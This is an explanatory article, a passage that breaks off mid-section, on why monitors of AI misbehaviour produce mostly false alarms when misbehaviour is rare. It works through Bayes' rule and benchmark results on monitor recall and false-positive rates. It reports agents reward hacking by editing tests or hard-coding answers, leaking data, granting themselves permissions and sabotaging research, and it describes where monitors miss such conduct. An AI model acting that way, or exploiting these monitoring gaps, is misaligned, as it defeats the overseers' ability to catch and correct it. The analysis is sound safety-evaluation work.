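# Detecting rare AI misbehaviour: do larger models and added reasoning overcome the base-rate problem?

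## What is a misbehaviour detector, and how is it scored?

A misbehaviour detector reads what an AI model has written or done and gives a score, or a yes or no, for whether it contains misbehaviour. Most detectors are now language models themselves. Developers may run them on chat replies, coding agents' logs or whole research projects. When misbehaviour is rare, even a detector that seldom flags innocent cases can produce more false alarms than correct detections. This is the base-rate problem, and it is an open question whether larger models, or models that reason before they answer, overcome it.

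Misbehaviour detectors matter because AI systems now produce more work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they go in) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was thin, since the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. This was one company, unusually keen on AI and with no cap on its AI spending, so the pace may not be typical.

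Other evidence points the same way, though less strongly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests arriving faster than reviewers can handle them at many organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that open-source AI research code gets less human review as signs of AI automation increase, although the gap between AI-written and other changes (a median of 8.1 percentage points) disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The shift has gone further at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. That reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws, and a misbehaviour detector works the same way but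 looks for misbehaviour instead.

### What detectors look for

A harmful chat reply is the simplest target because the whole case fits in one message. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for AI monitors, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe safety violations as typically explicit in the response text. But a detector can still miss many of them. In *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to label text safe or unsafe. At its default setting, the model caught 97% and 89% of the harmful replies in two test collections, but only 53% and 55% in two others. Collections differ in their definition of harm and in how obvious the harm is, and a subtly harmful reply can pass for an ordinary one.

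A coding agent that cheats on its tests leaves more evidence, spread over more text. Developers give the agent a set of tests that its program must pass. Instead of writing a correct program, the agent can edit the tests or write code that returns the expected answers only for the tested inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that any pass had to be a cheat. AI monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems, but 42–65% on realistic tasks that involved several files.

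Those two sets of tasks differ in complexity as well as in length. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) isolates length by stretching the same kind of transcript (the record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one task) from 2 turns to 64. Two of its seven monitors were near-perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-transcript results did not predict the drop. In that comparison, the monitors had a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply. With a single transcript, results were about chance at every length, between 49.6% and 50.3%. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because a single transcript had the same statistical distribution whether or not the agent had misbehaved, so no detector could have used it to tell the two cases apart.

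The third target is a research result that somebody has secretly made wrong. Even with the whole record, a reader may not see the fault without knowing what the right answer would have been. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert stand in for a misaligned AI researcher. The expert produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones from ten new research questions. A surprising result is weak evidence of sabotage, because when researchers tried to predict the results of six of the honest experiments, only about 40% of their answers were fully correct. Honest projects also contain errors, dead ends and questionable choices, which look suspicious to someone searching for sabotage.

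### Classifiers, monitors and auditors

How much material a detector receives and what it may do with that material matter as much as its target. A classifier in the narrow sense labels one message, or one question and its answer. A monitor reads an AI system's outputs or actions during the work or soon after it. Yang and colleagues, for instance, gave each monitor the task and the solution and asked only for a verdict. In a second version, a monitor that reported misbehaviour also had to quote the evidence.

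An auditor investigates possible misbehaviour. The 25 human auditors in the sabotage study had the final report, the code, the results and the logs of file changes and commands. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments, and they had 90 minutes of working time per project. The hardest version is open-world auditing, in which the auditor searches real, varied traffic for rare misbehaviour that nobody has fully described in advance.

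A tool built for single messages can fail badly on a sequence of actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 action sequences in matched ethical and unethical pairs, with each unethical one cut off before its first openly unethical step. Every remaining step looks defensible alone, and only the steps taken together show where the sequence is heading. On a scale from 0 to 1, human readers scored 0.907. Qwen3Guard-4B, a model trained to screen prompts and replies, scored 0.175, while a general-purpose model of the same size and family scored 0.510. Predicting misbehaviour is harder than recognising it afterwards, so the low score does not show that Qwen3Guard-4B is bad at screening prompts and replies.

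### A more capable detector, or one that reasons first

Two changes might improve a detector. One is to use a more capable model, whether larger, newer or better trained, on the same cases with the same instructions. The other is to keep the same model but let it write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. New commercial models often combine both changes, so comparing an old model with a new one may not show which change helped.

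Chegini and colleagues ran the same models in two modes. The model either wrote out its reasoning before classifying the case or classified it immediately. For the immediate mode, if a model reasons by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the answer so that it went straight to the label. Any difference between the modes therefore comes from the reasoning and not from a change of model.

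The agent being monitored may reason too. Its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, is evidence that a monitor can read alongside the agent's commands. *AutoMonitor-Bench* includes cases with and without this reasoning. The value of this evidence depends on how the agent writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring its coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning that a difficult task required) and its legibility (whether a reader can follow it). A monitor may read pages of the agent's reasoning and give an instant verdict, or see only the final answer and deliberate at length. An experiment that adds the agent's chain of thought to the monitor's input therefore tests the effect of better evidence, not whether the monitor itself should reason.

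### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring a detector requires first deciding which cases count as misbehaviour, which is not always obvious. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of test cheating, counts an agent as cheating if it edits the test files but not if it only reads them. The study uses one check that inspects the submitted code and another that looks for changes to the test files, and the two can give different results for the same episode. An apparent detector error may therefore come from a difference in how misbehaviour is defined.

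Suppose the labels are sound. A detector reads 10,000 cases, of which 10 are bad. It catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. In whole numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misbehaviour | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are bad, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here about 100 out of 9,990. Yang and colleagues instead report a miss rate, which is one minus recall, and a false alarm rate, which is the same as the false-positive rate.

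Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are misbehaviour. In the table, it is 9 out of about 109, or 8%, so someone reviewing the flags would find that roughly eleven of every twelve are false. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, since the detector is right in 99% of cases, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right in 99.9%.

Most detectors produce a score before a verdict, so they can trade one kind of error for the other. Chegini and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the label "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". The auditors in the sabotage study estimated the probability of sabotage, from 0 to 100%. A threshold turns these scores into flags, and each threshold gives a recall and a false-positive rate, together called an operating point. With the threshold at 54%, Shenoy and colleagues found that the human auditors flagged 51% of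 the audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of the audits of honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised recall to 82% but also raised the false-positive rate to 73%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The human auditors reached 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so their result is compatible with guessing.

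AUROC covers the whole curve, including parts where the false-positive rate is too high for practical use. Work on rare misbehaviour therefore also needs recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. To measure recall at 1% false positives, the evaluator tightens the threshold until the detector flags at most 1% of innocent cases, then calculates the share of bad cases it still catches. On the test collection where the Apple study's safety model caught 97% of harmful replies, it also flagged 18% of innocent ones, and at 1% false positives it caught none. A test set with fewer than 100 innocent cases is too small for this measurement, because a single false flag puts the rate above 1%.

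Another common score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it depends on how common bad cases are in the test set. *PreAct-Bench* reports F1 scores, and the smallest general-purpose model it tests scores 0.667 in all five subject areas, while a larger model from the same family scores 0.510. The smaller model probably got its score by flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 when half the cases are bad (recall 1, precision 0.5). With 10 bad cases in 10,000, flagging everything would score about 0.002.

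Nearly all of these test sets are about half misbehaviour, which makes testing cheaper but precision much higher than it would be in use. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the table were bad instead of 10, the detector would make 900 true flags and 90 false ones, for a precision of 91%, with the same recall and false-positive rate. For precision to reach even 50% at the original prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Shenoy and colleagues make the same adjustment for their human auditors. If sabotage occurred in 1% of projects and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the audits flagged at a 50% threshold would involve sabotage.

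Error rates carry over to real traffic only if the cases there are like those in the test. Real traffic may contain more hard negatives (innocent cases that resemble misbehaviour), which raise the false-positive rate whatever the prevalence. Auditors' expectations can also affect error rates. The human auditors knew that half of the projects were sabotaged. Someone who expected one in a hundred would presumably report lower suspicion throughout, which would shift the operating point even if the ranking of projects stayed the same.

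Prevalence can also directly affect how well a detector works when the detector judges several cases together. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 coding transcripts, singly and in groups of up to ten. The best model's score rose from 45% on single transcripts to 63% in groups. This score averages F1 for the cheating and innocent transcripts, so it is not the percentage of cheating transcripts caught. Detection improved when a larger share of the group was innocent, apparently because the model had more ordinary work to compare with the cheating. For a detector that works this way, recall measured at one prevalence may not hold at another.

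## How low must the false-positive rate be when misbehaviour is rare?

The answer follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability that a detector flags a bad case into the probability that a flagged case is bad. Write π for prevalence, t for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Among all cases, a share πt is bad and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is innocent and flagged. Precision, P, is the bad share of everything flagged:

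P = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

In the earlier example, with 10 bad cases in 10,000, πt is 0.0009 and (1 − π)f is about 0.01, so P is about 8%, which matches the result from counting.

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing the bad flagged share by the innocent flagged share gives

P / (1 − P) = [π / (1 − π)] × (t / f)

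So the odds that a flagged case is bad are the odds before the flag multiplied by t/f. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls t/f the likelihood ratio and applies this calculation to the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest. At 1% prevalence, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99, so the detector must flag bad cases at 99 times the rate of innocent ones for half its flags to be right. At 0.1% prevalence, the ratio must be 999.

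Better recall can supply very little of this. A detector that already catches half the bad cases can at most double t/f by catching all of them, whereas f can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand. Solving for f gives the highest false-positive rate that still delivers a chosen precision:

f = [π / (1 − π)] × t × (1 − P) / P

The true prevalence is usually unknown, so the table takes three values, all with 90% recall.

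| Prevalence | Highest f for 10% precision | Highest f for 50% precision | Highest f for 90% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.035% | 0.28% | 0.03% | 0.0035% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |

For half the flags to be right at 0.035% prevalence, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one innocent case in 3,200. At 0.001% prevalence, the limit is one in 111,000.

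These figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the detector moves to new cases, but even then precision changes with the share of cases that are real. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) demonstrates this with financial data, where every flag could be checked against official calendars. The detector looked for sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures as a sign of an official economic announcement. On the Federal Reserve's own meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real and 9% of flags were false. On a broader set of business days, 10.5% of candidates were real and 82% of flags were false. Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third, where the measured value was 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. The detector was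 poor, with a false-positive rate of about 36%, but that rate could not be measured on the Federal Reserve dates because every candidate there was real.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Systems that search computer logs for break-ins face the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit these systems more than missed attacks do. In a fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he credits the approach to papers by Matthews from 1996 and 1997 and works through an example.

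A small computer installation with a couple of dozen users might write 1,000,000 log records a day. If it has two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of a detector's alarms would be correct. Cutting recall to 70% lowers this precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Records that raise no alarm are almost always harmless, but only because intrusions are so rare.

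Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 meant about 100 false alarms daily. One security officer might just manage to investigate them all, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so for two real intrusions. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would already lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

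Axelsson found that several published detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his requirement. The best came close to meeting it, but that result may not generalise beyond the test data. He noticed that in a large evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks while false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary traffic. A test of AI monitors has the same weakness if it includes new kinds of misbehaviour but takes its innocent transcripts from a familiar source.

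### How much better must a detector become?

Suppose that scores for innocent cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that scores for bad cases follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

At an AUROC of 0.94, the average bad case scores 2.2 standard deviations above the average innocent case (d = 2.2). Flagging only 0.01% of innocent cases requires a threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the innocent average. That is 1.52 standard deviations above the average bad case, so only about 6% of bad cases reach it. For 90% recall at the same threshold, the average bad case would have to score 1.28 standard deviations above it, which requires d = 5.0 and an AUROC of about 0.9998. A detector that accurate would misrank roughly one pair of bad and innocent cases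 in 5,000, compared with one in 17 at an AUROC of 0.94.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.94 | 45% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.9998 | 99.6% | 97% | 90% |

Real scores may not follow the normal model, especially in the tails, where the threshold sits. Suppose that one innocent case in 1,000 looks so much like misbehaviour that the detector gives it the score of a bad case. For the detector in the bottom row, AUROC would fall only from 0.9998 to 0.9993, but the false-positive rate at 90% recall would rise tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The tails can also make detection easier than it would be under the normal model. If some misbehaviour leaves an unmistakable trace, such as a deleted test file, a detector may catch those cases with almost no false alarms, whatever its AUROC on the rest.

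Rescaling a detector's scores does not make it better at separating bad cases from good ones. Developers often recalibrate scores so that, for example, 90% of the cases scored at 90% turn out to be bad. Pollanen proves that any such adjustment that keeps the cases in the same order leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged at the matching threshold. The new scores only reflect more accurately how weak the evidence is.

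### A published detector at lower prevalence

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that depart from their task in harmful ways, such as leaking data or giving themselves extra permissions. Language models generated the transcripts from 127 incident patterns. The monitor reads each action before the agent carries it out, and a single flag is enough to flag the whole transcript. The main detector, GPT-4.1-mini with a structured safety prompt, flagged 95.4% of 108 harmful transcripts and 5.6% of 108 clean ones. Neither set of transcripts shared incident patterns with the development data.

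The likelihood ratio is therefore about 17. Felicia and colleagues calculate a precision of about 60% at 8.1% prevalence, the share of harmful transcripts in their larger test collection. They call that share conservative because failure rates reported elsewhere are higher, but several of those rates come from benchmarks, and harmful transcripts could be far rarer in ordinary use. With the same error rates, precision is 15% at 1% prevalence and about 1.7% at 0.1%. For precision to reach 50% at 0.1% prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to just under 0.1%, an almost 60-fold reduction.

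A rule-based detector in the same test used 847 text patterns, which matched 86% of the harmful transcripts but also 78% of the clean ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.1. At 8.1% prevalence its precision is 8.9%, so a flagged transcript is hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Most of its flags on harmful transcripts also came before the agent had done anything wrong.

The false-positive rate of the GPT-4.1-mini monitor differed greatly between test sets. On a second set of 1,278 transcripts, matched in harmful and clean pairs, it flagged 36.4% of the clean ones and caught only 62% of the harmful ones. At those rates, precision at 8.1% prevalence would be about 13% instead of 60%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to clean transcripts that were artificially hard for this monitor, and regard the smaller set as the fair test. That may be right for their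 benchmark, but a company can't tell from either figure how many such transcripts its own traffic contains, and that number can change precision more than fourfold.

Claude Opus 4, also tested in the study, had the same 5.6% false-positive rate at fifty times the price. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only 0.9% of the clean transcripts and caught 88% of the harmful ones. If 0.1% of transcripts were harmful, about 9% of its flags would be correct. On the paired set, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason before giving its verdict lowered the false-positive rate only from 36.4% to 35.4%.

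The false-positive rate per transcript also depends on transcript length. Transcripts in *StepShield* average about 13 steps. If errors at each step were independent, flagging 5.6% of clean transcripts would mean a false flag on about 0.45% of steps. At that rate, the monitor would flag 44% of clean transcripts that were ten times as long. Errors within a transcript are probably correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a false-positive rate measured on short tasks is still not a reliable estimate for agents that work for hours.

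### Scores that hide the problem, and scores that show it

As the earlier example showed, accuracy hides the base-rate problem. AUROC hides it too, because it does not depend on prevalence. Pollanen gives approximate precision figures for a tool with an AUROC of 0.70: 70% when half the cases are positive, 25% when 10% are, and 10% when 3% are. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) rejected AUROC because a detector's value depends on the costs of its errors and the probability of an attack, and AUROC includes neither.

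A third score is designed to be unaffected by how rare the misbehaviour is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares how easily a monitor can spot particular behaviour in different AI models. Some models misbehave more often than others, so precision and F1 would differ between them even if the monitor worked equally well on each. The study therefore multiplies recall by the true-negative rate, the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. With both at 99%, the product stays at 0.98 however rare the behaviour becomes.

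Multiplying recall by the true-negative rate makes sense for comparing models, but the product is a poor guide to how many of the flags a reviewer sees would be correct. For a monitor with 99% recall at 0.1% prevalence, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises precision from 9% to 91%, but raises the product only from 0.980 to 0.990.

The choice of score can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images, both singly and combined in an ensemble. The ensemble looked better in the main results. At 1% prevalence, however, the paper puts the precision of one single model at 57% and that of the ensemble at 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

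Precision at a stated prevalence shows how the rarity of misbehaviour affects a detector's reliability. *PreAct-Bench* calculates it from recall and the false-positive rate, so a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases can still give a figure for rarer misbehaviour. It also reports the share of bad cases missed, which is necessary because high precision doesn't guarantee high recall. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2006), Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon point out that precision can reach its maximum as false alarms approach zero, even if recall also approaches zero. For example, a detector that flags one blatant case a year and misses all the others may have perfect precision. They propose plotting recall against precision at the expected prevalence, because an ordinary ROC curve crowds all the useful thresholds into a narrow strip at its left edge.

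Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also works, and readers can combine it with whatever prevalence they think likely. But the fixed rate must be low enough. At 1% false positives, even perfect recall gives a likelihood ratio of only 100, so precision cannot exceed about 9% at 0.1% prevalence, or about 3.4% at 0.035%.

### How many innocent cases does a test need?

A small test cannot establish a very low false-positive rate, even if the detector flags no innocent cases. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false flags among n independent innocent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if a detector makes no false flags in n innocent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n.

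Finding no false flags in 300 innocent cases therefore only rules out false-positive rates above about 1%. To show 50% precision at 90% recall, a detector would need to be tested on about 330 innocent cases without a false flag if prevalence is 1%, about 9,500 if it is 0.035%, and about 333,000 if it is 0.001%. With one false flag, the test at 0.035% prevalence would need about 15,000 innocent cases.

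In Shenoy and colleagues' study of research sabotage, two of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects put the probability of sabotage at 90% or more, and none of the 49 audits of honest projects did. Every flag at that threshold was correct, but the researchers declined to treat the false-positive rate as zero. By the rule of three, a false-positive rate of 6% would be compatible with the result, and at 1% prevalence it would reduce precision to about 0.6%.

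In *StepShield*, o4-mini wrongly flagged one of 108 clean transcripts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate of about 0.02% to 5%. At 0.1% prevalence and 88% recall, precision could therefore be from about 2% to almost 80%, a range too wide to show whether the detector would be useful.

The test cases have to be independent and innocent as well as numerous. Thousands of variations on a few dozen templates may be poor evidence of how often a detector flags other kinds of innocent work. If an evaluator takes 10,000 transcripts from real traffic and assumes they are all innocent, three or four would contain misbehaviour at 0.035% prevalence. A perfect detector would flag those and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 0.035%, which is already above the limit in the table. Someone therefore has to read every flagged case before counting it as an error.

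### When are mostly false flags acceptable?

Responding to flags can be worthwhile even when precision is below 50%. Axelsson asked what false-positive rate an operator would tolerate. Ulvila and Gaffney replied that the right threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost, which depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, responding to a flag is worthwhile whenever precision is above 1/(1 + C). With C = 500, the minimum precision is about 0.2%.

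They applied this to the DARPA evaluation, which had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, a prevalence of about 0.0065%. With C at 500, the best setting for one detector had 72% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.015%. By Bayes' rule, only about 24% of its flags would be real intrusion attempts. Responding to the flags still had the lowest expected cost per session, at 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with about 0.033 for ignoring them all. They found that at prevalence above 0.71%, treating every session as an intrusion had the lowest expected cost.

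We can use the same reasoning to calculate the cost of finding each real case of misbehaviour in AI transcripts. Suppose a company runs *StepShield*'s GPT-4.1-mini monitor on 1,000,000 transcripts, and that checking a flag takes ten minutes, costs $10 and always shows whether the flag was correct.

| Prevalence | Real finds | False flags | Review cost | Cost per real find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
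| 1% | 9,540 | 55,440 | $650,000 | $68 |
| 0.1% | 954 | 55,944 | $569,000 | $596 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 55,999 | $560,000 | $59,000 |

The total cost hardly changes, because almost all of it is spent reviewing false flags. At 0.1% prevalence, 98% of reviews find nothing, but the programme still pays for itself if each case caught prevents more than about $600 of harm. Catching an agent about to delete a customer's database is well worth that much, though catching one that hard-codes the answer to a single test may not be. Catching an attempt to sabotage safety research could be well worth even $59,000.

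The number of reviewers can be a tighter limit than the budget. If the million transcripts arrive every day, 57,000 checks of ten minutes each would occupy almost 1,200 people full time. A fixed price per check also leaves out Axelsson's worry about operators. Someone who has dismissed fifty false flags in a row may check the next one less carefully and miss misbehaviour that the detector flagged, which would lower overall recall.

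The harm from a false flag also depends on what follows it. A short review does no harm to an innocent user, while stopping an agent halfway through a task can seriously disrupt the user's work. In Pollanen's setting, a false flag can put a person in jail. At 3% prevalence and a likelihood ratio of 4, courts would detain about nine people to prevent one violent offence, which is a precision of 11%. The same precision would be excellent if each flag led only to a ten-minute log check.

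Reviewing a project flagged for the most subtle misbehaviour takes considerable work, and it won't settle whether the flag was right if reviewers do no better than the human auditors in the sabotage study.

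## Do larger and newer models make better detectors?

Larger and newer models are often better detectors, but comparing recall alone usually overstates the improvement. A new model may catch more misbehaviour than an old one only because it flags more of everything, or raise fewer false alarms only because it flags less. An operator could get either effect by moving the old model's threshold. A fair comparison therefore requires both recall and the false-positive rate.

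### Better separation or a shifted threshold?

Citation checking is a useful test case because the right answers are easy to establish. Language models sometimes invent references, and the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models, none of which could look anything up, on 513 genuine bibliography entries and 606 false ones. Some of the false entries were entirely invented, and others were real papers with an altered title, author list or venue.

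GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. The newer GPT-5.4 caught fewer false entries, 76.7%, but wrongly flagged only 22.8% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.4 would therefore have higher precision at any given prevalence, because precision then depends on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, which is 3.4 for GPT-5.4 and 2.0 for GPT-5.1.

A higher ratio does not prove that GPT-5.4 is better at telling false entries from genuine ones, because a stricter threshold raises the ratio of almost any detector. The fair question is how much GPT-5.1 would catch if it, too, flagged only 22.8% of genuine entries. The normal model from the previous section gives an estimate, because recall t and the false-positive rate f together fix d, the distance between the average bad and innocent scores:

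d = Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(f)

For GPT-5.1, d is 0.98 + 0.22, or about 1.2. With a threshold strict enough to match GPT-5.4's false-positive rate, GPT-5.1 would catch about 68% of false entries, for a ratio of 3.0. GPT-5.4 caught 77%, and its d is about 1.5, so it does separate the two groups better. But the stricter threshold alone would have produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement in the ratio.

The table shows the same calculation for other detectors in the study. Precision is calculated for 2% prevalence, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for citations in conference papers. The first row shows a simple program that checks whether an entry's DOI (its permanent identifier) exists.

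| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Ratio | d | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 2.3 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4% |
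| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same recall, but DeepSeek-V3.2 achieves it by flagging most entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags so few entries that it has the best precision, even though the two Claude models are better at distinguishing false entries from genuine ones. Under the normal-distribution model, Opus 4.7 would catch about three-quarters of false entries if its threshold were strict enough to flag only 5% of genuine ones, compared with Gemini's 48%.

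At 2% prevalence, a detector needs a ratio of 49 for half of its flags to be correct, and none of these detectors comes near that. Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag about eight references in a paper with 50 genuine ones. The DOI lookup, which uses no AI, has nearly the same precision as Opus 4.7 but misses almost four-fifths of the false entries.

Access to databases did not fix the problem. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five lookups per entry, its recall rose to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose, to 47.8%. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate stayed at 2.0, so precision stayed at 4%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, although every database lacks some real papers. The lookups did help the model separate false entries from genuine ones, but only by increasing the number of false entries it caught, without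 reducing the number of genuine ones it flagged.

### What size buys within one model family

*AutoMonitor-Bench* is the broadest comparison of models on misbehaviour itself. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, half of them innocent. The other half covers three types of misbehaviour: safety violations, such as insecure code; wrong answers that a model gives because a hint in the prompt pointed to them; and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing what the user wanted.

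Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The rankings for individual families show how often a larger model improves on both counts. (OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, so the table assumes that the lighter version is the smaller one.)

| From smaller to larger | Missed misbehaviour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
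| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | fewer | fewer |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | fewer | fewer |
| Qwen3, 4B to 14B | fewer | more |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash-Lite to Flash | fewer | more |
| GPT-5, Nano to Mini | fewer | more |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B to 7B | more | fewer |

Only the first two steps up in size are clear improvements. In the other four, the larger model may be better at telling misbehaviour from normal behaviour, or it may just have a different threshold for raising an alarm. Results for newer versions are also mixed. GPT-5 Mini ranked better than GPT-4o Mini on both false alarms and misses, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 raised fewer false alarms than GLM-4.6 but missed more misbehaviour.

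Small differences in rank deserve little weight. The ranking puts GPT-4o Mini above Gemini 2.5 Flash for false alarms, but the more detailed results reverse that order. In the detailed results, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o Mini caught 64% of misbehaviour and flagged 32% of innocent cases when asked for a plain verdict, while DeepSeek-V3 caught 83% and flagged 41%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 2.0 for both models, so the same share of their flags would be correct despite the large gap in recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best ratio of the four models with detailed results, at 2.4. At 0.1% prevalence, about one in 420 of its flags would be correct.

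The effect of a different prompt can be mistaken for the effect of a different model. When the prompt also required the monitor to quote evidence, Gemini's recall rose from 85% to 93% and its false-positive rate from 36% to 58%, so the ratio of recall to false positives fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly moves the operating point. They also chose mainly models costing less than $10 per million output tokens, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the most expensive ones.

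The benefit of size also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. On insecure code, Qwen3-4B caught 41% of bad cases and flagged 29% of innocent ones. Qwen3-8B caught 85% and flagged 40%, a large gain in separation that raises d from 0.3 to 1.3. On specification gaming in code, recall rose only from 51% to 57%, while false positives rose from 35% to 47%. The ratio of recall to false positives fell from 1.5 to 1.2, so the larger model mostly just flagged more cases. The results may differ because spotting insecure code depends on knowing common vulnerabilities, which larger models tend to know more of, while spotting specification gaming requires judging what the user wanted. The two Qwen models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

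### A case where the numbers cannot decide

*PreAct-Bench*, whose monitors see only the harmless-looking steps that lead up to an unethical act, shows why this question is hardest to answer at low false-positive rates. Qwen3-4B caught about 40% of the unethical sequences and wrongly flagged none of the innocent ones. Qwen3-30B caught 73%, and its reported precision implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. (Both are the versions that answer without extended reasoning.)

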